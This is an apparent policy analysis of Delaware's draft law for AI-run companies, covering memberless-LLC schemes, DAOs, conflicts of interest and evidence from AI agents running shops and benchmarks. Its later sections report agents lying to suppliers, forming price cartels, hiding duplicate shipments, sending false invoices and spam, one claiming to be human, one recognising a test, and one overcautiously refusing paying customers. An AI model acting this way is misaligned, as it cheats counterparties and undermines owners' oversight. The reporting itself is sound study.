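The software could be simple. One of Bayern's examples is a network of vending machines that takes payment in Bitcoin and pays people to restock it. Such a company would need access to a lawyer, since it would lose any lawsuit it failed to answer, but the founder could put one on retainer before leaving.

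### Can an LLC exist without a member?

The fourth step is the most controversial, because LLC statutes generally dissolve a company that has lost its last member and doesn't replace them within a grace period. This period gives a dead owner's heirs, for example, time to arrange a replacement. The uniform act that many states have copied allows 90 days. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) quotes New York's statute, which allows 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. Delaware's default is 90 days, which the operating agreement can also change.

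Bayern's argument relies on that flexibility. If the agreement can change the period, a founder could presumably set it to 500 years. He also points out that Virginia lets an LLC begin without any members and sets no default deadline for finding one.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written several replies to Bayern, argues that an LLC is by definition an organization with members and stops being one when the last member leaves. He thinks courts would reject any other reading as absurd. Bayern replies that a definition doesn't override a statute's working rules, and that several statutes expressly allow memberless companies for limited purposes. Even a dissolved LLC can own property and go to court while it settles its affairs, which may take years.

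Bayern also asks what a court would achieve by intervening. He imagines a robot that uses an LLC to buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC and sue. The seller has been paid and nobody has lost anything, so it is hard to see what the court should put right.

This is persuasive about the house, but a court might well first consider the device after a company had hurt someone and run out of money. The injured person would argue that the founder was still responsible, and the judge would have good reason to read the grace period narrowly. Delaware's wording supports that reading, because the period is for admitting a new member and Bayern's founder never intends to admit one. Bayern's four-step version would probably fail in Delaware, though no court seems to have ruled on the question.

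Bayern's alternative is for the founder to form two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then withdraw from both. Each company still has a member, so the rule about memberless companies doesn't apply, and the same software can control both. LoPucki doubts that an LLC can last without members but thinks this version would work.

A founder could also keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern suggests recruiting 1,000 strangers, requiring 990 of them to agree to any change, and paying 20 of them to vote no every time.

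The simplest method needs only one owner who does not interfere with the software, as Bayern pointed out on Oxford Law Blogs (2019). He has also called this arrangement fragile, because a sole owner can normally rewrite the operating agreement at any time. An AIC would be fragile in the same way, which should reassure Suleyman.

### The article in *Science*

Daniel Gervais and John Nay brought the idea of a memberless LLC to a wider audience in their 2023 *Science* article, *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*. "Interspecific" refers to a legal system that people would share with AI agents as a new "species" of legal subject, the prospect that alarms Suleyman. Gervais and Nay argue that the law is more prepared for AI agents than many people believe. They would rather give AI a legal form than try to ban its development, because a legal form gives people an entity to sue.

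In a newspaper version of their argument, Gervais and Nay give the example of an LLC whose partners have all died. The example shows that a company can be without an owner for a time, but not that it can stay that way. In Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's more cautious description, the *Science* article claims that nothing in several states' law "clearly prevents" an AI agent from operating a company with no human at the helm.

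That claim is defensible, but the lack of a clear prohibition isn't permission. A landlord offering such a company a ten-year lease would want to know whether a court might dissolve the company after 90 days. Legislators therefore have a reason to settle the question by statute, whether or not they like Bayern's device.

### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki thinks ownerless companies would be dangerous. He calls a company an "algorithmic entity" when software controls it without human participation and nobody can modify the software any longer. Bayern saw few drawbacks to such companies, because software with one willing human partner can already do the same things.

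LoPucki replies that the human partner is a safeguard. Even an unscrupulous person would usually refuse to do some things, and the police can arrest him. Software may have no such scruples and can't go to prison. It can also copy itself into new companies. LoPucki imagines ten governments, each with a 90% chance of banning algorithmic entities. If the software formed a company under each government, one would survive on average. If the governments decided independently, the chance that at least one survived would be about 65%.

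LoPucki expects these companies to do best in crime. Software without a company might extort a ransom in Bitcoin, but it would struggle to spend the money openly. A company could rent property, open a bank account and sue its debtors. A founder might also hope to escape blame for whatever the software did later. LoPucki bases this prediction on incentives and gives no example of a real algorithmic entity, though his account of how criminals use ordinary shell companies is well documented.

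He doubts that governments could prevent any of this. They compete to register companies, and registration fees and related taxes made up 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004. If one state banned algorithmic control, founders could register in another. Bayern agrees in *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (Cambridge University Press, 2021) that prevention would be very hard, partly because there are so many jurisdictions.

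Governments also often don't know who controls a company. LoPucki cites an experiment in which researchers asked 3,773 firms in 181 countries to help them set up anonymous companies. Almost half of the firms didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% didn't ask for any identity document.

In 2018 LoPucki thought Congress was unlikely to require companies to disclose who controlled them, but Congress did so at the start of 2021 by passing the Corporate Transparency Act. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so most companies again do not have to disclose who controls them under that law.

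Opening a bank account is a more practical obstacle, because a federal rule that took effect in 2018 requires banks to identify an individual with significant responsibility for managing the company. The founder in Bayern's scenario could open the account before withdrawing from the company, or the software could use cryptocurrency instead. An AIC that opened an account would presumably have to name such an individual too.

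### Companies governed by blockchain software

Several states already let software help govern a company, but they wrote those laws for software much simpler than today's AI. In a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, members typically vote with digital tokens on how to spend shared money. Programs called smart contracts, which run on a blockchain, count the votes and make the payments. If the members vote to pay a designer $5,000, the program can send the money without a treasurer.

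Vermont passed a law in 2018 letting LLCs arrange their governance "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology". Wyoming followed in 2021 with a law specifically for DAOs. Dilendorf's *Forming and operating a Wyoming DAO LLC* (2021), a law firm's guide, explains that an LLC becomes a DAO by stating in its articles of organization that it is one, and that ordinary LLC law covers whatever the DAO law doesn't. Under ordinary LLC law, a Wyoming DAO whose last member leaves has 90 days to find another.

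Wyoming's law originally let founders choose an "algorithmically managed" company, which was run by a smart contract. The legislature amended the law in 2022 to give members a role in management in every case. Tennessee's 2022 law lets a company be managed by either its members or a smart contract. Utah's 2023 act recognises decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) as legal entities and requires their code to be public.

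Unlike an AI agent, a smart contract carries out set instructions when specified conditions arise. It can release the designer's $5,000 after a vote, but it wouldn't normally choose the designer or negotiate the fee. A DAO also usually lets many people share control, whereas an AIC would have one owner. Anyone can usually read a DAO's code, while an AIC's public filing wouldn't even name its agent.

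Tennessee may come closest to letting an AI serve as a company's manager today. A founder there could write a smart contract that carries out whatever an AI model recommends and put the contract in charge. A court might not accept this, since the legislature was writing about code that follows fixed rules.

### What would the draft bill add?

Under the Delaware House draft, the coffee company would no longer need an employee to hold the manager's post, and a roaster would not have to wonder whether a human had authorized the software to buy beans. The owner would also get special liability rules and perhaps exemptions from other laws, neither of which Bayern's legal arrangement provides.

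In other ways the draft is stricter than existing LLC law. An AIC would dissolve without a grace period once it had no member, and the operating agreement couldn't change that. Because the member can retrain the agent, an AIC wouldn't normally be an algorithmic entity in LoPucki's sense.

But because the draft doesn't ban indirect ownership, it seems to allow Bayern's two-company version. If the owners of the coffee machine LLC transferred that company to its own AIC, the two companies would own each other and the AI agent would control both. The next version of the bill should close that gap.

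If the legislature dropped the bill, the coffee machine LLC could still hand its bean business to an AI agent and have an employee approve everything. Luna, the agent in Quinn's report, already manages a shop without a law like the one Delaware is considering. An ordinary LLC wouldn't have to tell its suppliers that software was making its decisions, keep a record of each one or hold a minimum amount of capital.

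To prevent AI-run companies, Delaware would have to restrict what human managers may leave to software. Founders could then register elsewhere, including offshore, as the AIC's supporters warn. The restriction would also be hard to write, because many ordinary businesses already let software reorder stock and set prices without human approval.

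## Why do Delaware officials and their partners want it?

Supporters of the AIC think that software will run businesses whether or not any state approves, and that people will be safer if it does so inside companies that courts and regulators can reach. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez published the fullest version of this case in *Fortune* on July 14, 2026. They think a ban would fail, and propose instead to "wrap AI in legal form". They argue that injured people could sue the company, that its log would make the agent's conduct traceable, and that a supervised test would give lawmakers evidence. They also argue that if the United States gave such businesses no legal form, they would move offshore or onto anonymous networks.

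The article also appeals to history. The corporation, the series LLC (one company divided into compartments with separate assets and debts) and the public benefit corporation, which pursues a social purpose alongside profit, all met resistance before they spread. But these examples are all successes, and early resistance is sometimes justified. Wyoming's "algorithmically managed" company lasted about a year before the legislature gave members a role again.

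Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's most ambitious claim is that democratically made law is "the ultimate source of AI alignment". Alignment is the effort to make AI do what people intend. Statutes record what a society has agreed on, and judges have long experience applying them to unforeseen cases. Suleyman, who wants AI to pursue goals that humans set, could accept much of this. But a statute can guide an agent only if somebody builds its rules into the software, and the draft bill leaves that to the owner.

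### Someone to sue

If an anonymous AI agent ordered $8,000 of coffee beans by email and never paid, the roaster might have nobody to sue. An AIC would have a named owner and an address for court papers. Werbach argues that existing law can't solve this problem alone, because courts also need ways to trace what caused a loss and to decide whose authority an agent had.

However, an AIC helps the roaster only if whoever runs the agent chooses to form one, which a cheat wouldn't do. During the test, every applicant would already be a registered Delaware entity, so the roaster could sue it without an AIC. WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* reports that legal scholars doubt the proposal makes clear who would be responsible for an agent's bad behaviour.

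The argument would be stronger for a permanent law than for the sandbox if banks and suppliers began to refuse agents with no registered company behind them. Honest operators would then have a reason to register, and an unregistered agent would look suspicious. The sandbox could show whether banks and suppliers value registration, but it would be too small to change how they treat agents outside it.

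At a June meeting of the sandbox subcommittee, which he chairs, Callahan argued that the problem is urgent because the investment bank Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to stock trading platforms, according to Spotlight Delaware. The example is good evidence that agents are doing serious work. But Morgan Stanley is heavily regulated and easy to find, so a customer who lost money through the bank's mistake would know whom to sue.

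### Would a logging rule be enough?

Software can leave better evidence than a human manager. A buyer may misremember why she chose one roaster over another, but an investigator can read every message an AI agent received and sent, if someone kept them.

Delaware could require logging without creating a new kind of company. It could pass a law requiring any business that lets an AI agent make contracts or spend money to record what the agent does and keep the record for a fixed period. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires systems it classes as high-risk to be able to log events automatically, whatever kind of company uses them. Unlike the AIC's logging duty, a general rule would also cover an LLC whose employee approves an agent's decisions without reading them.

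A separate company does make a log easier to use. If the coffee machine LLC ran its bean business from its main bank account, an investigator would have to work out which payments the agent had made. An AIC would have its own account, and the agent would make nearly every payment from it. But an ordinary subsidiary would separate the payments just as well, so a logging rule and a subsidiary would provide most of the benefit.

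The records might also disappear too soon. Someone with a claim against a dissolved AIC could have three years from a published notice to sue, but the owner would have to keep the test records for only two years after leaving the sandbox. A supplier could sue in time and find that the owner had lawfully deleted the log.

In any case, few people could trace anything. In July 2025, Callahan told the Commission that a sandbox would have regulators "and the public, involved from the start", as Government Technology reported. Under the draft, regulators could read an AIC's records and people who sued it could probably obtain them, but the public could not.

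### What could a 30-month test show?

Patibanda-Sanchez makes a sensible case for testing first. She told the Commission that the state should not first try AI-run companies under a permanent law, without knowing what would happen. How much the state learned would depend partly on how many firms joined, and no official seems to have published a forecast. Britain's financial regulator, whose 2016 sandbox became a model for others, ran 41 tests in its first two rounds.

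Even that many companies would provide little evidence about rare disasters. In the earlier example, the coffee company had a 2% chance each year of a $3 million accident. If ten AICs with the same risk each ran for two years, there would be about a 67% chance that none of them had an accident. With 41 companies, the chance would still be about 19%. Two years without an accident at ten companies would be consistent, by the usual 95% standard, with a true risk of up to 14% a year.

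Small errors are much easier to measure. An agent that placed 50 orders a day would place 36,500 in two years, which is enough to show how often it exceeded a spending limit or ignored the operating agreement. The test could also show whether banks would open accounts for AICs, whether suppliers would give them credit and which state rules hinder them.

To judge whether the agents did well, the committee would need figures from similar businesses that people manage, or from ordinary LLCs that use the same software. The draft doesn't require such a comparison or define what would count as failure. The committee would also choose and watch the participants, so they would probably behave better than firms that formed AICs later under a permanent law. Those later firms would be using newer agents as well.

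### Would the businesses move offshore?

Founders shop around for company law. In 1999 the European Court of Justice began to let entrepreneurs form a company in one member state and do all their business in another. In a 2008 article, the economists Marco Becht, Colin Mayer and Hannes Wagner examined more than two million British company registrations and found that registrations from other EU countries rose greatly after the court's rulings. The founders were mainly avoiding minimum capital requirements and set-up costs at home.

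This supports the claim that companies move, but it is a problem for the AIC, which has its own minimum capital requirement. A founder who wanted to set up an AI-run business cheaply could do so without going abroad, by forming an ordinary LLC and appointing a human manager who left the decisions to software.

A new legal form doesn't necessarily attract businesses, either. Wyoming created the LLC in 1977, but few businesses used it in the following decade. It became popular only after the Internal Revenue Service ruled in 1988 that a Wyoming LLC could be taxed as a partnership. An exemption from some state rule might similarly attract businesses to the AIC, but nobody has yet named a rule that they want to escape.

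Founders may soon have more permissive places to set up AI-run companies. Javier Milei, Argentina's president, has proposed a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots would run, with no need for a human shareholder, owner or director, according to Mentat's *The human-optional corporation*. The Marshall Islands already recognises decentralized autonomous organizations. Neither example shows that AI-run businesses are leaving the United States.

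American courts can sometimes reach a foreign company that trades with Americans. If a Marshall Islands company sold contaminated coffee to an office in Ohio, an Ohio court could usually hear the case, and the injured workers could try to collect from any American bank account the company had. Collecting would be much harder if the company kept all its money in anonymous cryptocurrency accounts. But a founder who chose such accounts to avoid the courts would be very unlikely to give them up to form an AIC, which would have a named owner and a regulator entitled to see its records.

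The offshore argument is most convincing for businesses that would accept supervision in exchange for legal certainty, and would move to another country if they could get that certainty only there. No one knows how many such businesses there are. The argument also works better against a ban than against Suleyman's request that lawmakers reconsider, because businesses could still use an ordinary LLC if lawmakers dropped the bill.

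### What Delaware stands to gain

Taxes and fees from companies bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. Patibanda-Sanchez has been open about wanting the AIC to add to that revenue.

Delaware would gain little money directly at first. An AIC would pay $1,000 a year, whereas an ordinary Delaware LLC has for years paid a flat $300. A hundred AICs would bring in $100,000 a year, and the application fee could cover only the cost of running the sandbox. If the AIC became permanent and 23,000 of them existed, about 1% of the figure Quinn gives for businesses in the state, they would pay $23 million a year. If all 23,000 would otherwise have been Delaware LLCs, the state would gain only $16.1 million, less than 1% of what it already collects from companies.

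Delaware's larger interest is protecting the $2 billion. In January 2024 the Court of Chancery struck down Elon Musk's pay package of about $56 billion at Tesla, and Musk told other founders not to incorporate in Delaware. Tesla's shareholders voted that June to move its legal home to Texas, which opened a specialist business court the same year. Several other companies have chosen Nevada, whose law makes it harder for shareholders to sue directors. Delaware responded in March 2025 by making it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a company's controlling owner.

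Members of the AI Commission have described the sandbox in similar terms. Molly DiBianca called it a way to use "our small state in a competitive way", and Stephanie Hansen, a state senator, said in the governor's press release that it would put Delaware "ahead of other states", Delaware News reported. But the AIC wouldn't address the complaint that drove Tesla away, because Musk's dispute was with a shareholder and an AIC would have only one owner. The AIC might help Delaware's reputation as the place where new kinds of company start, but it would give large corporations little reason to stay.

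Wilmington's lawyers would gain work too, because disputes over an AIC's transactions would have to go to the Court of Chancery. Established registered agents would also gain work, because only firms that already represented more than 50 other entities could represent an AIC.

None of this shows that the officials are wrong about traceability or offshore companies, just as Microsoft's interests don't show that Suleyman is wrong about the AIC. But it is a reason to distrust the officials' judgment about when the test has succeeded. The Innovation Attorney asks whether the money will lead legislators to make the AIC permanent before courts have heard enough cases to show how it works.

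### What does Norm Ai sell?

Norm Ai is a New York company that turns legal requirements into instructions and checks for AI agents, mainly in regulated industries. Its "legal engineers" are non-practising lawyers who translate legal judgment into software. An affiliated law firm, Norm Law, provides human review. In July 2026, the month of the *Fortune* article, Norm Ai announced $120 million of new investment at a valuation of $1.2 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*. Khosla Ventures led the investment, and Blackstone also took part. Norm Ai says its customers manage more than $30 trillion in assets.

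An AIC would be a natural customer for Norm Ai. The AIC's manager would have to document every action, and The Innovation Attorney explains that Norm Ai's software could produce that record. The draft doesn't mention Norm Ai or require anyone to buy such software. But if the Sandbox Committee made AICs safer by requiring automatic checks for approval, Norm Ai would be well placed to sell those checks.

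A company that makes fire alarms may be right that a building needs them, but the owner should ask someone else how many to install. Similarly, Delaware could have engineers with no stake in the result set the technical conditions.

The official who would run the program and the founder of the company building it wrote the plan's public case together, which The Next Web called "the catch." But *Fortune* disclosed both authors' positions, and they say in the article that Norm Ai leads the partnership. Norm Ai's website introduces the article by Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez as the announcement of the company's partnership with the state. Nay had already argued for giving AI agents a legal form before the partnership, in the 2023 *Science* article.

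### Who wrote the draft?

Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, works at Richards, Layton & Finger, a corporate law firm in Wilmington. Practising lawyers commonly draft Delaware's company law, and a committee of the state bar proposes most changes to the corporation statute.

He was working with material from the AI Commission's sandbox subcommittee and from a separate group that Patibanda-Sanchez formed. The commission doesn't name that group's members in its annual report. The Innovation Attorney says that she engaged Norm Ai to help design the AIC and that the bill was "drafted alongside" the company. That doesn't establish which clauses, if any, Norm Ai proposed, or when it became involved.

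Spotlight Delaware could not establish whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the sandbox. In April 2026 the billionaire investor Mark Cuban wrote on X that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to hold a steady value. Governor Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to Delaware's initiative. Cuban's post can't have started the project, because the legislature had ordered work on a sandbox in June 2025. His version would also be open to anyone, whereas a committee would choose the participants in Delaware's.

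Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez ended their article by inviting companies that build AI agents to help develop the framework, but they didn't name any that had accepted. TechSpot reported that Comer requested documents in October, and those may show which companies accepted.

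## How well do AI agents run businesses today?

AI agents can now do most of a manager's tasks, but nearly all the agents researchers have put in charge of real businesses have lost money. Some have lied to suppliers or billed strangers for work they hadn't done. Agents are quickly getting better at making money, but their conduct isn't improving as steadily.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave when they run businesses, owns Andon Market, the San Francisco shop managed by the agent Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, makes the management decisions, while people greet customers and restock shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

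In its first two weeks, Luna made mistakes with employees' schedules and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. It bought too many candles, for example, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders correctly thought unlikely. In September the news site SFGATE visited and found no customers, nothing useful for sale and a business losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Schäfer reported the same month in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the employees seemed content.

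Many new shops with human managers lose money in their first months too, and nobody has run a similar shop nearby with a human manager for comparison. But most of a shop manager's job is choosing things that people want to buy, and Luna doesn't appear to be good at it.

In August, Luna made headlines over the dismissal of an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna issued repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. This account is more careful than most headlines, which said that the AI had fired the worker. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the relevant policy, which it had written itself, and needed a reminder.

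So the shop has more human oversight than its publicity suggests. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says its businesses have no human "decision-makers", although Fortune (2026) reports that the company has built in protections for the workers. Delaware's draft bill wouldn't require anyone to review a dismissal at an AIC.

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. The company sells a platform called Pion for businesses run by AI agents. That is a reason to distrust good results from Andon Labs, but most of its results are unflattering.

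Its café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, is doing no better. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, the AI model's fees equal or exceed the café's takings. A human manager's wages would also exceed the takings, so the café's main problem is a lack of customers.

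### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried something similar on a smaller scale with Project Vend, in which a version of Claude called Claudius ran a shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests. But it lost money, let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

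Other agents Andon Labs was running at the time did no better. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) called them "clearly not ready for managing businesses" by themselves. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. The agents often put pleasing customers ahead of making money, and one sold store credit at a discount without recognising that this was a loan on terrible terms.

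By December 2025 Claudius was making a profit. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius now ran on newer models and had better tools for tracking stock and customers. It also had to follow procedures, such as checking a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price, and Anthropic thought this was among the most useful changes.

Adding an AI supervisor helped less. Anthropic made a second agent the shop's chief executive, but that agent approved customers' requests for leniency far more often than it refused them. The two agents also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. The AI checker in Norm Ai's compliance model may well do better, since it compares each action with fixed limits and lacks a chief executive's broad discretion, but an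 owner should test it first.

Claudius still made legal mistakes. It was ready to agree to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price, until somebody pointed out that a 1958 federal law bans onion futures. It also remained easy to manipulate. According to Slashdot, *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded a related machine in their newsroom to give away its entire stock. An AIC's customers would have an even stronger motive to try this, because they could keep what they got.

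### Vending-Bench

Testing AI agents in real shops is slow and expensive, so Andon Labs also runs a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The model pays $2 a day for the machine's location, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The model's score is its final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

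Scores have risen quickly. Grok 4.3, an earlier model from Elon Musk's xAI, finished with $35, while Grok 4.7 finished with $10,537 in September 2026. Across all developers, the best score has grown by about $822 a month. The table gives the leading results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and the company's observations of each model's conduct.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
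|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not been charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |

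These balances leave out the cost of running the model, which was $810 for a simulated year with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting that cost and the initial $500 leaves a profit of about $14,200 for Astra and about $13,800 for Sol. Both would be large returns on $500 if a real vending machine behaved like the simulated one.

A skilled person could apparently do much better. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy would earn roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times Astra's balance. If the best score kept growing by $822 a month, it would reach that figure in almost five years. But the estimate isn't based on people taking the test, and progress may well speed up or slow down.

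Newer models don't always score higher. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, ranked only 12th. It recognised the test and recalled details from the paper describing it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. Fable treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and a customer's complaint as a possible exam question. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

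Fable was partly right, because the simulation does include dishonest suppliers and sudden closures. Its low score may be a poor guide to how it would run a real business. Good results have the same problem, since a model that recognises a test might behave more honestly than it would when running a real one.

### Businesses with real money

Three tests in the second half of 2026 gave agents real bank accounts. In July, the research company Bottleneck Labs put GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of a live iPhone app for 24 hours and told it to grow the business as much as possible. Bottleneck Labs reports in *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* that the agent made several legitimate improvements to the app's code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The number of users rose from 61 to 66, but the agent brought in no revenue, and Bottleneck Labs put the total loss at $447.

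The company repeated the experiment with seven models, giving each one $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the models again earned nothing. They cost about $2,800 to run and spent another $360 on purchases. Almost all of them chose to do nothing most of the time, and one paused for more than 40 hours straight.

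Agents came closer to success in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test that Andon Labs published on December 5. In it, AI models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business. After 77 hours, all 15 had lost money. Together they had made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

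GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because it did the least, losing an average of $89 per business and selling nothing. It applied the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. It also made 21 requests for human help. Under the draft bill, an AIC's owner wouldn't have to keep anyone available to answer such requests unless the Sandbox Committee required it.

Fable made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly energy reports for builders and printed programmes for funerals. It still lost an average of $203 per business because it spent so much on advertising. About 1.7% of people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, Fable would have made about 26 sales and taken in roughly $1,640 instead of $698. If the extra orders had cost nothing to fill, its five businesses would then have lost less than $100 in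 total.

Few human founders would turn a profit within 77 hours of opening, so this was a harsh test. Andon Labs concluded that the models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close, which seems fair. The AICs that firms proposed might be easier to run than these start-ups. For example, the coffee machine LLC described earlier already has customers who need beans, so its agent would mostly have to reorder stock and fill orders. An agent would probably do best in an established business with steady demand, but none of these tests involved one.

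### Lies, cartels and false invoices

An owner needs more from a manager than profit. An agent that makes money by cheating could expose the company, and perhaps its owner, to lawsuits.

Andon Labs examined how Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 negotiated in Vending-Bench. Since models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed it had made the number up. All three models lied by this standard.

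In one run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that a previous distributor had charged it certain prices "for months". It had understated each price by about a fifth, and it had bought from that distributor for about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for each soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price.

Human buyers also bluff, and no one has measured how often they do it in the same situation. But inventing a rival offer can be unlawful. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue his landlord for allegedly inventing another offer to get him to pay more rent. An agent could repeat the lie to hundreds of suppliers.

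Grok 4.7's conduct is more worrying for a company that relies on its manager's records. When suppliers mistakenly sent the same order twice, Grok kept quiet and recorded in its notes that this was its policy. GPT-6 Sol sold stock that it had promised to withdraw from sale. The suppliers and customers were simulated, so nobody lost anything, but a real supplier might never have discovered the missing goods.

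Andon Labs found these lies by reading the models' notes, emails and reasoning and comparing them with the true prices. This supports the case for logging what agents do, but the logs were useful only because somebody checked them, and the supplier that matched the $1.00 soda price had no way to do so.

Some agents also fixed prices. In the competitive version of the test, models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. In one series, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Under US federal law, competitors can commit a crime by agreeing to fix prices, even if one of them later breaks the agreement.

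In Bottleneck Labs' second experiment, the models' messages went to real people. Qwen 3.8, a Chinese model, sent so many emails that service providers blocked it. It then switched to the payment company Stripe and invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Another model, Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Bottleneck Labs immediately cancelled the invoices and disabled the accounts.

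No one told Qwen to send false invoices, but the instruction to make as much money as possible didn't rule them out. Vending-Bench likewise tells a model that only its final bank balance counts. A sensible owner would give an agent better instructions, for instance by using the company's operating agreement to forbid lying.

Clear rules seem to help. Andon Labs banned unsolicited messages in its December test, and the accounts of it mention no spam. But the models and set-up were also different, so the rules may not be the only reason. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do, and promised customers things it did not yet have.

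### Does better performance bring better conduct?

Supporters of the AIC can point to how quickly agents are improving. Claudius went from losses to profit in about six months, and Vending-Bench scores that would have led the field in early 2026 now look ordinary. Agents are likely to be much better at running a small business by the time Delaware's sandbox could open, probably at the end of 2027, so a law based on how agents such as Luna perform today would soon be out of date.

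Suleyman's concern about control applies even if agents are competent, though, and the evidence on control is less encouraging. GPT-6 Sol made 50% more money than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was also the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it each time, but it made less money than Opus 5, which had joined cartels in every game.

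The top scorer, GPT-6 Astra, never lied, so success doesn't require dishonesty. An AIC's owner with test results like these could choose a model that is both profitable and honest. But the next version of that model may not perform as well, and the owner could switch to it without testing it unless the Sandbox Committee required a new test after every change.

Agents also fail in opposite ways. Qwen did far too much, while GPT-6.2 Astra was so cautious that it refused customers. A spending cap would limit the damage from an overactive agent but wouldn't stop false invoices, which cost almost nothing to send. The company would also need to limit outgoing bills or check that each one matched a real order.

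### What happens when the money runs out?

None of these experiments tested how an agent treats creditors when its company can't pay them all. In Vending-Bench, the test eventually ends if the model can't pay the daily fee, just when a real company's creditors would start to worry. In the tests with real money, the agents spent small sums that the researchers had provided and could afford to lose.

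Suppose the coffee company has $30,000 left and owes its roasters $50,000. The agent could stop trading and tell the owner. It also has worse options, such as ordering more beans on credit on the chance of a good month, or paying only the roaster whose beans it needs next. An agent whose only goal was to maximize the bank balance might keep ordering, because an insolvent company has little more to lose. The draft doesn't specify when an agent must stop buying on credit.

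People were also watching the experiments. At Andon Market, people reviewed the dismissal, and Bottleneck Labs decided after a day to stop running its first agent. An AIC's owner might not check on it for weeks. But researchers often give agents unusual freedom to see what goes wrong, while an owner with several hundred thousand dollars at stake would have good reason to set limits and read the accounts.

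Researchers could test much of this before any state passed a law. They could give an agent a simulated company with debts it can't pay, make its suppliers and lenders hard to distinguish from real ones, and see whether it reports the problem or hides it. They could then repeat the test with different instructions and spending limits, and with human managers for comparison.

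## What does James Comer want to know, and what can Congress do?

James Comer has asked Delaware what safety assessments the AIC proposal is based on and what role industry played in it. The state doesn't seem to have answered publicly, and Comer will lose the chair of his committee on January 3, 2027. Congress could still override much of Delaware's law, but only by regulating the companies themselves, because it can't order a state legislature not to pass a bill.

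### The letter to Governor Meyer

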